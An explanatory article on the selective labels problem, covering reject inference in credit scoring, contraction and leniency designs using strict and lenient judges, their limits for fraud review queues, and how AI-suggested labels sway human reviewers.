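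*Hard cutoff* uses a model trained on accepted applicants to score the refused ones, and labels them bad if their predicted risk exceeds a threshold. If the model predicts a 10% risk for each of the 300 refused applicants and the threshold is 50%, the method labels them all good, and the default rate in the data falls to 4%.

*Parcelling* divides applicants into score bands and randomly labels the refused applicants in each band as good or bad. The probability of a bad label is the default rate among accepted applicants in that band, multiplied by a factor for how much riskier the refused ones are. With a factor of 2, the lender would label 60 of the 300 as bad, for a rate of 16% overall. The analyst can't estimate the factor from the labelled data. Kozodoi and colleagues tried 1, 2 and 3 and settled on 1, which treats refused applicants as no riskier than accepted ones with the same score.

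*Reweighting* applies inverse-probability weights to the accepted applicants and assigns no labels to the refused ones. Crook and Banasik describe the usual procedure in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* The analyst estimates every applicant's chance of acceptance from past decisions and gives one weight to each band of similar chances. If the 500 applicants form one band, each of the 200 accepted applicants counts 2.5 times. The default rate within the band stays at 10%, but the band has more influence on the new model. Hand and Henley had already questioned such methods in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993). One of their objections, as Crook and Banasik explain it, is that reweighting gives biased estimates if the old decision used facts that affect repayment and are missing from the new model.

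*Heckman-style models* estimate two equations together, one for acceptance and one for default. Each equation has an error term for unrecorded influences, and the model estimates the correlation between the two errors. If people accepted despite poor records default less than those records suggest, the correlation is negative, and the model raises its risk estimates for refused applicants. The version for yes-or-no outcomes is called a bivariate probit. Banasik and Crook point out that if a lender followed a known rule exactly, the acceptance equation has no error, so there is no correlation to estimate.

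*Bias-aware self-learning* is Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, and it labels only a few refused applicants. It has four steps:

1. An algorithm called an isolation forest measures how closely each refused applicant resembles the accepted ones. The method discards the least similar, and can also discard the most similar, who would add little information.
2. A simple logistic regression scores a random selection of the rest. The method labels the safest few as good and a larger number of the riskiest as bad.
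3. A more powerful model, made of boosted decision trees, trains on the accepted applicants and the newly labelled ones.
4. The process repeats until the model stops improving on a test set that includes refused applicants, whose outcomes the method has to estimate.

The simple model does the labelling because its predictions are less extreme, and because decision trees cannot extrapolate beyond the range of values in their training data. With the settings chosen for Monedo, each round sampled 30% of the refused applicants and labelled the safest 1% and the riskiest 2% of that sample, which was about 160 people out of some 18,000 in the first round. The 300 refused applicants in the example would probably get no labels, because their scores are not extreme enough.

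### Small gains from better training data

Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model with each method and tested it on Monedo's random sample. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. The other column gives the share of accepted loans that would be bad if the lender accepted only the applicants the model ranked safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

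| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | .798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | .668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | .744 | 30.2% |
| Hard cutoff | .803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman model with boosted trees | .803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | .804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | .804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | .817 | 22.1% |

The best method would prevent about 18 bad loans in every thousand. Four others made almost no difference, and the remaining two did serious harm. Labelling every refused applicant as bad fails because perhaps a fifth of them would have repaid. The bivariate probit performed poorly with Monedo's 2,409 features, and because Monedo's approval process was fully automated, there was little human judgement for the method to detect. In a simulation, Heckman-style correction outperformed self-learning only when staff overrode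 more than a fifth of the model's decisions.

The small differences in the table are less certain than the paper's standard errors imply. Those errors, about .001 for AUC, come from repeatedly resampling the same 1,967 borrowers, and more resampling would shrink them without adding information. A standard formula gives an error of about .01 for one AUC measured on that many people. Comparisons between models are more precise, because all the models are tested on the same borrowers, so the advantage of self-learning is probably real. But the four methods with AUCs of .803 or .804 can't be reliably distinguished from ignoring refused applicants.

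The table also doesn't show how much damage the selective labels did. Measuring this would require a model trained on the outcomes of many applicants of every kind, and Monedo had such outcomes for only 1,967 people. We can measure the damage with the British data because the lender gave credit to nearly all of the 12,208 applicants. It also recorded whom it would normally have refused. Crook and Banasik counted an account as bad if the lender passed it to debt recovery within 12 months.

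Under its normal rules, the lender would have accepted about two thirds of these people. A model trained on that group had an AUC of .782 when tested on all applicants, compared with .784 for a model trained on everybody, so there was almost nothing for reject inference to correct. Nearly 30% of the people the lender would normally accept were bad credit risks, so its ordinary data already included many such borrowers.

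Crook and Banasik then simulated stricter lenders. They built a scoring rule from the 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales, and trained models on the top fifth, the top two fifths, and so on.

| Share accepted | AUC tested on accepted applicants | AUC tested on all applicants | AUC on all after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | .865 | .782 | .737 |
| 40% | .825 | .793 | .710 |
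| 60% | .818 | .801 | .792 |
| 80% | .811 | .804 | .804 |
| 100% | .805 | .805 | – |

Even the strictest lender's model ranked applicants nearly as well as the model trained on everybody (.782 against .805). Some of that difference must come from the amount of data, since the strictest lender's model was trained on 1,289 cases and the full model on 6,446.

Much of the strict lender's disadvantage came from its choice of threshold. Its model classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for the full model. If the lender had kept its model but set the threshold to match the true overall bad rate, it would have reached 72.6%. A few hundred randomly approved loans would be enough to estimate that rate to within about five percentage points, so a small random sample could recover most of the lost accuracy without reject inference. Labelling refused applicants by hard cutoff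 left the strict lender's accuracy almost unchanged, at 69.8%.

Banasik and Crook's later paper shows that reweighting made the strictest lender's model worse because it gave too much influence to a few accepted applicants who were unusually likely to repay. In that lender's training data, 167 accepted applicants had to represent 5,157 people in the range of scores where the lender refused nearly everyone. About 90% of the 167 repaid, compared with 61% of the applicants the lender would have refused. At the bottom of the range, 37 people represented 4,641, so each counted about 125 times.

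The bivariate probit raised the AUC of the strict lender's model only from .7842 to .7844. It estimated that the correlation between the errors in its two equations was close to zero. Combining the bivariate probit with reweighting cut the share of applicants classified correctly from about 70% to 57%.

Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Reject inference methods in credit scoring* (2021). Their main criticism was that most methods never state their assumptions formally. They tested the methods on simulated data and on loans from CACF, a large European lender, found none that was consistently best, and advised care in using the classical ones. By contrast, *Bound and Collapse Bayesian Reject Inference for Credit Scoring*, which treats refused applicants' outcomes as missing not at random, reports better classification on real data. But Kozodoi and colleagues'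 survey lists it among the studies that did not test on a representative sample.

### Larger errors in evaluation

A lender without a random sample usually tests its models on accepted applicants. To measure the error this causes, Kozodoi and colleagues estimated each model's performance from Monedo's accepted applicants and compared the estimate with the result on the random sample. The typical error in AUC was .123, far larger than the .018 difference between the best training method and ignoring refused applicants. An error of that size can make a good model look mediocre or a mediocre one excellent.

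Their remedy, Bayesian evaluation, adds refused applicants to the test set and gives each a probability of default, usually from the lender's existing model. It uses that probability to draw a random outcome for each of them, then calculates the performance measure for the whole test set. It repeats the draw and calculation many times and averages the results to get the estimate.

For example, suppose a new model accepts 1,000 people, of whom the old model had accepted 700 and refused 300. If 105 of the 700 defaulted, a test on accepted applicants gives a bad rate of 15%. If the old model put the average risk of the 300 at 40%, Bayesian evaluation adds about 120 defaults and estimates 22.5%. If their true risk is 50%, the correct figure is 25.5%. The old model's scores were too optimistic, but using them reduced the error from 10.5 percentage points to 3.

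On Monedo's data, Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error in AUC from .123 to .011, and the error in the bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Reweighting the accepted applicants left the errors almost unchanged, at .128 and 3.2 points. Bayesian evaluation needs data on accepted and refused applicants from the same period, in the proportions in which they apply, so a lender that has deleted its records of refused applicants can't use it.

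Testing on accepted applicants can also lead a lender to choose the wrong model. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) had used the same applications, when the lender was called Kreditech. Labelling all refused applicants as bad slightly raised the AUC on accepted applicants, from .730 to .733, but lowered it on the random sample from .801 to .680. Across 28 versions of self-learning, the rank correlation between results on accepted applicants and results on the random sample was −.0009, so results on accepted applicants would not have helped a lender choose among them.

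Testing a model only on accepted applicants can make it look worse or better than it is. In the 2019 study, a model that ignored refused applicants had an AUC of .73 on accepted applicants and .80 on the random sample, so the usual test understated how well it ranked people. This is probably because accepted applicants resemble one another, while the random sample includes obviously bad risks, who are easy to rank. The same test overstated the quality of the loans: among the 30% ranked safest, about 84% of accepted applicants were good risks, compared with 79% in the random sample. In the British data, the AUC was too high on accepted applicants. Because the direction of the error varies, a lender can't correct its figures by subtracting a fixed amount.

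Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a retraining loop. In each of 500 rounds, 100 people applied, 70 of them bad risks, and the lender accepted the 15 with the lowest predicted risk. It then added their outcomes to its data and retrained the model. The model's bad rate appeared to be about 1.4% when measured on accepted applicants, but it was about 21% on a representative sample.

The 1.4% and 21% bad rates describe different groups. Both average over the safest 20–40%, but the 1.4% is for people who had already passed a strict test, so it covers roughly the safest 3–6% of all applicants. The 21% is for the safest 20–40% of all applicants, so it is not the bad rate on the loans the simulated lender was making, which the lender could learn by waiting. Only 30% of applicants were good, so even a perfect model would average about 7% on this second measure. The lender would be misled if it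 used the 1.4% to predict what would happen if it changed its model or accepted more people.

The harm to training was smaller in the simulation. The retrained model kept improving as loans accumulated but remained worse than an oracle trained on every applicant's outcome. The retrained model's bad rate was on average six percentage points higher, and self-learning closed about a quarter of that gap. The oracle received 100 outcomes a round and the lender received 15, so part of the gap, especially early on, came from the lender having less data.

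Measured by the bad rate, selective labels caused an error of about 20 points in evaluation and six in training. The gap was smaller at Monedo, where evaluation was off by 3.6 points and the best training method gained 1.8. The harm to training was probably larger than 1.8 points, because no method is likely to remove all of it. Profit is another reason to fix evaluation first. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated that self-learning would earn up to 2.1 cents more per dollar lent, while Bayesian evaluation would earn up to 5.7 cents more by helping the lender choose how many applicants to accept. They assumed typical loan sizes and interest rates instead of using Monedo's accounts, so the comparison is more useful than the amounts.

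### Newer methods without a random sample

Most researchers still have no randomly approved applicants, and some have looked for a substitute. The 2019 study by Kozodoi and colleagues proposed a measure called *kickout*, which asks whom a lender would stop accepting after it applied reject inference:

kickout = (K_B / p − K_G / (1 − p)) / (S_B / p)

K_B and K_G are the numbers of bad and good borrowers that the new model drops, S_B is the number of bad borrowers the original model accepted, and p is the proportion of accepted borrowers who were bad. Suppose the original model accepted 1,000 people, 200 of them bad, and the new one drops 50 bad and 100 good borrowers. Kickout is then (250 − 125) / 1,000, or .125. Dropping people at random would give a kickout of zero on average. Kickout can be calculated without outcomes for refused applicants, but using it requires assuming that they are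 riskier than accepted ones.

Across the 28 versions of self-learning, kickout had a correlation of .41 with performance on the random sample, much better than AUC on accepted applicants did. With only 28 versions, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about .7.

*Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) makes this measure central to a method called confident inlier extrapolation. An isolation forest trained on borrowers who repaid picks out the refused applicants who resemble them, and a classifier selects those most likely to repay. The method does the same separately for defaulters, adds up to 1,000 newly labelled people to the training data, and repeats. It checks for outliers in every round, as the training data come to include more refused applicants, while self-learning excludes them only once, at the start.

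Ribeiro and Raimundo tested their method on LendingClub loans from 2009 to 2012. In most years, the model that ignored refused applicants had the highest AUC, and their method came within about 1% of it. Their method had the best kickout score, averaged over all acceptance rates, in most years. Neither result establishes which model would lead to better lending decisions, because they calculated AUC on accepted applicants and used kickout to decide which round's model to keep, which favours their method on that measure.

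LendingClub's records contain far fewer facts about refused applicants than about borrowers, so the researchers filled the gaps with values from similar borrowers. This makes the refused applicants look more like borrowers than they may have been. Mansouri also notes that the file records credit scores as the midpoint of a range for issued loans but not for rejected applications. An algorithm that searches for unusual cases could respond to such differences in record-keeping.

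*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small Malaysian businesses, offers even weaker evidence. It used its own model to score refused applicants, found none in the low-risk category, and took this as support for extending the model to new applicants. The scores do show that the model's ratings tend to match the lender's decisions, but the two would also match if both were wrong about the same kind of business.

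### From loans to fraud

Fraud models have the same evaluation problem when they are tested only on cases that an earlier decision selected. Bayesian evaluation could help a fraud team, but only with the kinds of fraud its model recognises. The insurer in the worked example caught 80 of 100 A frauds and none of 100 B frauds. Suppose its model scored unreviewed claims accurately, except that it treated B frauds as honest. Bayesian evaluation would add about 20 missed frauds to the 80 caught and estimate recall at 80%. True recall is 40%, so this estimate is too high, though it is closer than the 100% calculated from reviewed claims.

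The more cautious training methods have a similar limitation. Self-learning discards the cases least like the labelled ones, and confident inlier extrapolation uses only cases that resemble them. This filtering is sensible in lending, where guesses about unfamiliar applicants tend to be poor. In fraud detection, however, it could exclude the new schemes that the team most needs to find.

Fraud is also much rarer than default was at Monedo. A random sample of 1,967 of the insurer's claims would contain about 39 frauds, compared with 1,300 defaults in Monedo's sample of the same size, and reviewing it would take the whole team nearly ten months. Those 39 frauds would be enough to distinguish a recall of 40% from one of 80%, but would add little to the training data. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, self-learning helped most when 2–5% of accepted applicants were bad, and helped less when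 bad cases were rarer than that.

The credit studies also leave out opponents who adapt. The simulated lender saw the same mix of applicants in every round. Real borrowers change too, but a random sample of loans can stay informative for some time if the causes of default change slowly. A fraud team would have to keep sampling, because last year's claims contain no examples of a scheme invented last month. Fraudsters can also exploit random approval of suspicious payments. If they know that 5% get through, they can submit a hundred and expect five to succeed.

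The finding that selective labels harm training only modestly is therefore the least likely to apply to the insurer. Many of the British lender's ordinary customers defaulted, and even the strictest hypothetical lender accepted a fifth of all applicants. The insurer reviews only 2% of its claims, and in the worked example those include no B frauds.

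## Comparisons of strict and lenient decision-makers

Approving applicants at random is expensive, but some organisations get similar evidence without doing this because their decision-makers differ in strictness. Suppose a court's rota sends each defendant to whichever judge is on duty. One judge releases 90% of defendants before trial and another releases 70%. Chance determines who appears before which judge, so the two judges' defendants should be alike on average, even in facts that nobody recorded. The lenient judge therefore releases some people whom the strict judge would have detained, and the court can observe how they behave.

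Economists call studies that use such differences leniency designs. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, warn that assignment is rarely completely random. The US Patent Office, for example, first sorts applications by technology. The choice of examiner is effectively random only within a specialist group and period, so researchers have to compare examiners who share both. The examiner must also affect the outcome only through the decision, which would not be true if some examiners also gave firms useful advice.

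### How contraction works

Contraction, the method proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses a lenient decision-maker's cases to test a model. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 fail to return. Contraction tests whether a model would choose the 200 additional detentions better than the strict judge does.

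The analyst uses the model's predicted risk to rank the 900 people the lenient judge released, all of whom have known outcomes. Treating the 200 riskiest as detained lowers the release rate to the strict judge's 70%. If 90 of those 200 had failed to return, 90 failures remain among the other 700.

| | Released | Failures to return | Failure rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 | 20% |
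| Strict judge | 700 | 105 | 15% |
| Lenient judge, then model | 700 | 90 | 12.9% |

Detaining 200 of the 900 at random would have prevented about 40 failures. The strict judge prevented about 75, and the model would have prevented 90. The analyst did not have to guess any outcomes, because contraction only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known. The method therefore works even if the judges relied on facts missing from the data.

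For the same reason, contraction can't test a release rate above that of the most lenient judge. Nobody knows what the other 100 defendants would have done if released, so the analyst can't tell how the model would perform at a 95% release rate.

The last row of the table also combines the lenient judge's 100 detentions with the model's 200, and a model working alone might choose differently. Suppose it would release 30 of the people the lenient judge detained and, to keep the number released at 700, detain 30 more of those the judge released. If 6 of the 30 additional detainees had failed to return, 84 known failures would remain. The 30 newly released people could add between 0 and 30 failures, for a total of 84 to 114, so the model alone could do better or worse than the strict judge, who had 105. Contraction is therefore most reliable when the model would also detain nearly everyone the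 lenient judge detained, or when that judge detained very few people.

The comparison also needs many cases. With 1,000 per judge, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 105 and 90 failures about one time in four. When many judges have each heard only a few cases, the one who seems most lenient may have had an unusually easy set of defendants. A related problem in leniency designs is that a judge's measured leniency includes the decision in the case under study. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that this brings back some of the selection bias, and they recommend leaving each case out when calculating the leniency that applies to it.

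### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied contraction to bail decisions in New York City, using records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They grouped judges into fifths by leniency and started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth released. Additional detentions based on their model prevented more failures to appear than the same number of additional detentions by stricter judges.

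The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which the model decided every case. The model could reduce crime, which in the main analysis meant failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detentions by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Because this simulation releases some people whom judges detained, the researchers had to assume that those people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Contraction avoids this assumption. Judges may also have aims other than the outcome the model predicts, such as preventing violent crime, so a judge who does worse on failures to appear isn't necessarily deciding badly.

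Later research also suggests that New York judges' decisions could be improved. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of these judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the same differences among New York judges to train a model. Their data cover arraignments in the city from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released missed court or were rearrested. The researchers first imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. With random assignment, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be close to the rate for the whole population. No such judge exists, but some release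 85% or more, so the researchers extrapolate from the judges in their data.

Here is a simplified example with three judges:

| Share released | Misconduct among released | Known misconduct as share of all defendants | Possible rate for all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28% | 19.6% | 19.6–49.6% |
| 80% | 30% | 24.0% | 24.0–44.0% |
| 90% | 32% | 28.8% | 28.8–38.8% |

The misconduct rate among released defendants rises by 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so extending a straight line gives 34% if everyone is released. Raising the release rate from 70% to 80% adds misconduct by 4.4% of all defendants, or 44% of the additional people released. The rate is 48% for the next tenth of defendants, and the line implies 52% for the last. If judges agree on detaining the last tenth because those people are much more dangerous, their rate could be 80%, which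 would make the overall rate 36.8%. The data can't rule this out, but because the extrapolation covers only a tenth of defendants, even a bad guess about them has a limited effect on the overall estimate.

To train a model, Arnold and colleagues need more than the overall rate. The coefficients of a linear prediction are

β = E[XX′]⁻¹ × E[XY]

The first factor uses only recorded facts, which the court has for everyone. The second contains an average for each recorded fact, such as the share of all defendants who both have a prior felony conviction and would commit misconduct if released. Extrapolating each average across judges gives a model for all defendants without assigning an outcome to any individual.

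A model trained only on released defendants had a mean squared error of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from giving everyone a 50% chance. The corrected model's error was about 0.21, or about 12.5% lower. But the researchers calculated both errors from the same extrapolated averages they used to fit the corrected model. Fitting a linear model means choosing the coefficients with the lowest error on those averages, so the corrected model could not have had a higher error. The size of the improvement is therefore only as trustworthy as the extrapolation, although other ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

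The correction had little effect on racial disparities. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the uncorrected model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave white defendants. The researchers removed this gap with a separate adjustment to the recorded facts, with little loss of accuracy. An organisation that corrects for selective labels may still need to address discrimination separately.

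### What several decision-makers can and cannot reveal

Chen, Li and Mao (2025) show in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that, without the straight-line assumption, even perfect random assignment and large differences in leniency don't generally identify the probability of a bad outcome. They treat the assigned decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*, a factor that changes which outcomes are observed but is otherwise unrelated to them.

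With two decision-makers, their formula for an exact answer divides the additional bad outcomes by the additional releases. For the judges who release 70% and 90%, treating all defendants as one kind of case, this gives

(28.8 − 19.6) / (90 − 70) = 46%

If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, 46% is the misconduct rate among the additional people released. The rate among all defendants must be lower, because the lenient judge's cases show that it is at most 38.8%.

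The formula requires a further condition, which Chen and colleagues prove is necessary and sufficient. Among cases with the same recorded facts, unrecorded facts that affect the outcome must not be related to how much the choice of decision-maker affects the decision. This would hold if the lenient judge raised every defendant's chance of release by the same 20 percentage points, whether the defendant was dangerous or safe. It would also hold if the records contained everything useful for predicting the outcome. But real judges tend to agree about the safest defendants and disagree about riskier ones, as in the example, so the condition fails.

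Without that condition, the most one can get is a range. The worst-case bounds apply to each decision-maker separately, and random assignment means that they all bound the same quantity. For each kind of case, Chen and colleagues therefore take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound:

Lower bound = highest value of P(D = 1, Y = 1) across decision-makers

Upper bound = lowest value of P(D = 1, Y = 1) + P(D = 0) across decision-makers

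In the table, both bounds come from the judge who releases 90%, giving a range of 28.8% to 38.8%. The data provably can't narrow this range without more assumptions. The range can still be enough for a decision. For instance, if the court detains only people with more than a 50% chance of misconduct, the whole range is below that threshold.

These bounds can also use different decision-makers for different kinds of case. One loan officer might be lenient with self-employed applicants and another with students, so the officer with the highest overall approval rate may not be the most informative about either group.

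Chen and colleagues turned both results into training methods and tested them on 10,459 approved home loan applications. They hid some outcomes according to the decisions of ten simulated loan officers, who used a fact missing from the training data. Weighting the visible outcomes by recorded facts did about as well as ignoring the problem. The method based on ranges did better than either, especially when the missing fact strongly influenced approval. It also did better than the method based on the exact formula when the formula's condition held, probably because the formula divides by an estimated quantity that can be small and unstable. The experiment supports using ranges, but the researchers created both the officers' differences and the random assignment, and in a real bank the officers might all refuse the same applicants.

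### From courtrooms to review queues

Unlike a judge, who can receive any defendant, a reviewer receives only the cases that the flagging model selects. Whether comparing strict and lenient decision-makers also works for a review queue therefore depends on which decision hides the outcome, the model's or the reviewer's.

Even if the insurer divides its 200 flagged claims randomly among ten reviewers who differ greatly in strictness, none of them will review a claim below the threshold. For such a claim, every reviewer gives the same lower bound of 0 and upper bound of 1, and adding reviewers doesn't narrow the range. The insurer therefore can't use differences between reviewers to find the missed B frauds.

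Differences in strictness between reviewers can help evaluate a model on cases that reach a reviewer. Suppose an online shop randomly assigns suspicious payments to its staff, and one reviewer approves 80% of them while another approves 50%. Fraudulent payments that are approved later produce chargebacks, so the shop can apply contraction to the lenient reviewer's approvals and test whether a model would choose additional payments to block better than the strict reviewer does. For insurance claims the roles are reversed, because the strictest reviewer opens the most full investigations and so reveals the most outcomes.

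Both examples need an outcome that doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion. Chen and colleagues assume that any recorded label is true. If the only label is the reviewer's verdict, a lenient reviewer might clear a post that a strict one would remove. Comparing the two would then show how their standards differ, but the lenient reviewer's decisions would not reveal anything more about which posts should be removed.

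To learn about cases below the threshold, an organisation needs the model's selection to vary. In some settings, differences between locations can provide this variation. Chen and colleagues report that Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi (2022) extended contraction to immigration detention by using the effectively random assignment of detainees to prisons with different release rates.

Suppose the insurer has two offices, each handling 10,000 randomly assigned claims a month with the same model. North reviews the top 200 claims and South the top 600. Each office has 100 A frauds and 100 B frauds, and the B frauds still score as safer than ordinary claims. North finds 80 A frauds. South finds 80 in its top 200 claims and the other 20 in the next 400. North can infer from this that it misses about 20 frauds a month among claims just below its threshold. South can also test a new model by letting it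 choose 200 of the 600 reviewed claims and counting the frauds among them.

Neither office learns about the B frauds. South's results put the overall fraud rate between 1% and 95%, which is barely narrower than North's range of 0.8% to 98.8%. Extrapolation doesn't help either. Fraud falls from 40% of reviewed claims in North to about 17% in South, and a straight line through those points drops below zero before the share reviewed reaches 9%. A curve that levels off near zero would be more sensible, but it would imply that almost no fraud remained when half of it was still undetected. The New York researchers could extrapolate because some judges revealed the outcomes of 85% of defendants, while South reveals the outcomes of only 6% of claims.

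Even the modest inference about claims just below the threshold depends on conditions that real offices may not meet:

- Claims must reach the offices as if by chance. Offices that serve different regions have different customers and different fraud, and adjusting for recorded facts may not remove all of the difference.
- The offices must investigate equally well. If South reviews three times as many claims with the same staff, it may miss frauds that North would have found.
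- Fraudsters must not respond to the difference. If they learn that North checks less and submit more false claims there, South's results will understate what North misses.

A change in threshold over time can also serve as a comparison between strict and lenient decisions. If the insurer hires staff in March and begins reviewing 600 claims instead of 200, the March results can show what it was missing in February. Arnold and colleagues suggest that effectively random changes in policy could replace differences between judges in their method. The insurer would therefore need the threshold to change for a reason unrelated to fraud, such as new staff arriving on a date fixed a year earlier. If managers lowered it because they suspected a wave of fraud, the amount of fraud might itself differ between the two months. The insurer would also have to score both months' claims with the same version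 of the model and allow equal time for investigations to finish.

Fluctuations in workload might provide many small changes of this kind. A team that always reviews 200 claims reaches further down the ranking in a quiet month than in a busy one. Even if volume changes for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as a storm that brings in honest claims, the insurer would still have to compare similar types of claim across months, because the storm also changes the mix of claims.

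Lowering the threshold on the same score reveals only the cases that scored just below the old threshold. Two models built in different ways could reveal more. If the insurer randomly sent each claim to one of two models, and only one of them flagged B frauds, reviews of the claims it flagged would show what the other was missing, much as the security team's new model did for its older rules. A kind of fraud that both models score as low-risk would still go unreviewed.

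## Studies of reviewer verdicts as training labels

Comparing strict and lenient reviewers requires an outcome that eventually shows who was right, such as a chargeback or a missed court date. Many review queues have no such outcome. When a moderator removes a post as hate speech, or an investigator closes a claim as honest, the organisation usually learns nothing more about the case, so it trains the next model on the reviewer's decision.

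### From the target to the verdict

Reviewer verdicts are imperfect training labels for three reasons. Reviewers see only some of the cases, which is the selective labels problem. They may reach the wrong verdict on a case they do see. Even a correct verdict may not measure what the organisation wants to predict, as when moderators accurately apply a written rule that is a poor guide to which posts are harmful.

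Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, separate such problems with a causal diagram. They write Y* for the target, such as how toxic a comment is, and Y for the label on record, so their Y is only a proxy for the truth. A systematic difference between the two is *outcome measurement error*, which covers both wrong verdicts and verdicts on the wrong question. The diagram contains four other sources of bias:

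- Intervention effects, as when a social worker's visit itself makes a child safer.
- Selective labels.
- Selection bias, when past decisions depended on features of the case and some groups are therefore over- or underrepresented in the data.
- Confounding, when unrecorded facts influenced both the decision and the outcome.

The framework treats human annotation as a simple case in which only measurement error matters, because an annotator's opinion does not change how toxic a comment is. A review queue is more complicated because flagging a claim, though it doesn't make the claim fraudulent, determines whether anyone gives a verdict. The labels are therefore selective as well as fallible. If reviewers can see the score, the model also influences the labels later used to train and test it.

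Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 experiments on people who decide with a model's help. They found that 66 relied on the assumptions that the recorded label was the target, that the person and the model had the same information, and that the decision did not affect the outcome. They recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which researchers consider what concerns would remain if a model predicted the recorded label perfectly. If an insurer's model predicted its investigators' verdicts perfectly, it would repeat their mistakes, including clearing the frauds they always clear, and testing it against those verdicts would show no errors.

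### A second loop through the reviewer

The model can also affect its future labels by influencing the reviewer. An investigator opens a claim, sees a score of 0.92, and expects fraud. If the evidence is unclear, the score may lead the investigator to confirm it. The firm then records the claim as confirmed fraud and retrains on that label as though it were independent evidence, although the verdict partly repeats the model's prediction.

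The insurer's first model flagged 200 claims, of which 80 were fraudulent and 120 were false alarms. Suppose reviewers recognise all 80 frauds but wrongly confirm 20% of the false alarms, or 24 claims. The insurer records 104 frauds and calculates a precision of 52%, although true precision is 40%. In the next training set, 23% of the fraud labels are wrong.

If these errors were equally common among all kinds of honest claims, a reviewed claim with true fraud probability p would have a recorded fraud rate of p + 0.2(1 − p). The scores would be too high, but the claims would stay in the same order. Errors that are more common among high-scoring claims do more damage because they can change that order. Suppose that 60 of the false alarms come from people who recently moved house, that these claims have the highest scores of all the honest ones, and that all 24 wrong confirmations are among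 them. The recorded fraud rate among movers is then 40%, when the true rate is zero. A new model trained on these data would rank movers above a kind of claim with a true fraud rate of 30%.

Suppose the new model catches the same 80 frauds but flags 60 more movers in place of the other false alarms. Reviewers again confirm 40% of the movers.

| | Frauds flagged | False alarms confirmed | Measured precision | True precision | Fraud labels that are wrong |
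|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Reviewers sway towards the score | 80 | 24 | 52% | 40% | 23% |
| After retraining | 80 | 48 | 64% | 40% | 37.5% |

The insurer's measured precision improves twice, but its model gets no better at finding fraud. The bank that counted blocked applications as fraud had a similar problem without any reviewer, whereas a person approved every one of the insurer's labels.

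### How far suggestions move people

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to assign themes to 200 quotations from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and five people labelled each quotation. A control group worked unaided. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or already highlighted on the form.

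The majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without suggestions, and 81–87% when they worked with them. The researchers then used the majority's labels to evaluate GPT-4. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was .47 against the unaided labels and .79 against the assisted ones. GPT-4's answers were the same in both tests, so the whole improvement came from the change in the human labels.

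All five annotators endorsed 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and 38% when the form highlighted the model's suggestions, so agreement among them would not have revealed the problem. Quotations for one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The annotators also felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster.

These themes are open to interpretation, so some of the changes may have been improvements. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with right answers. They planted errors in greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and asked 2,784 people to check the figures. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Every participant saw suggestions,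 so the experiment measures how many errors survive a check, not how many the suggestions caused.

The experiment also tested some common remedies. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make people more careful later. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer of them, both wrong and right, and their accuracy hardly changed (68% against 66%). Among those who had answered an earlier survey, people with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics. In a fraud team, extra work could instead lead reviewers to reject more flags. If confirming a fraud requires a long report and clearing a claim takes one click, tired investigators may clear real frauds.

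*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that systems which recommend an answer lower the amount of evidence people require, while overall accuracy stays similar. Suppose the insurer's reviewers used to miss 10 of the 80 frauds and wrongly confirm 10 honest claims. With a recommendation on screen, they miss 2 and wrongly confirm 18. They make 20 errors in 200 cases either way, so their accuracy doesn't change, but measured precision rises from 40% to 48%, and the share of fraud labels that are wrong rises from 12.5% to about 19%.

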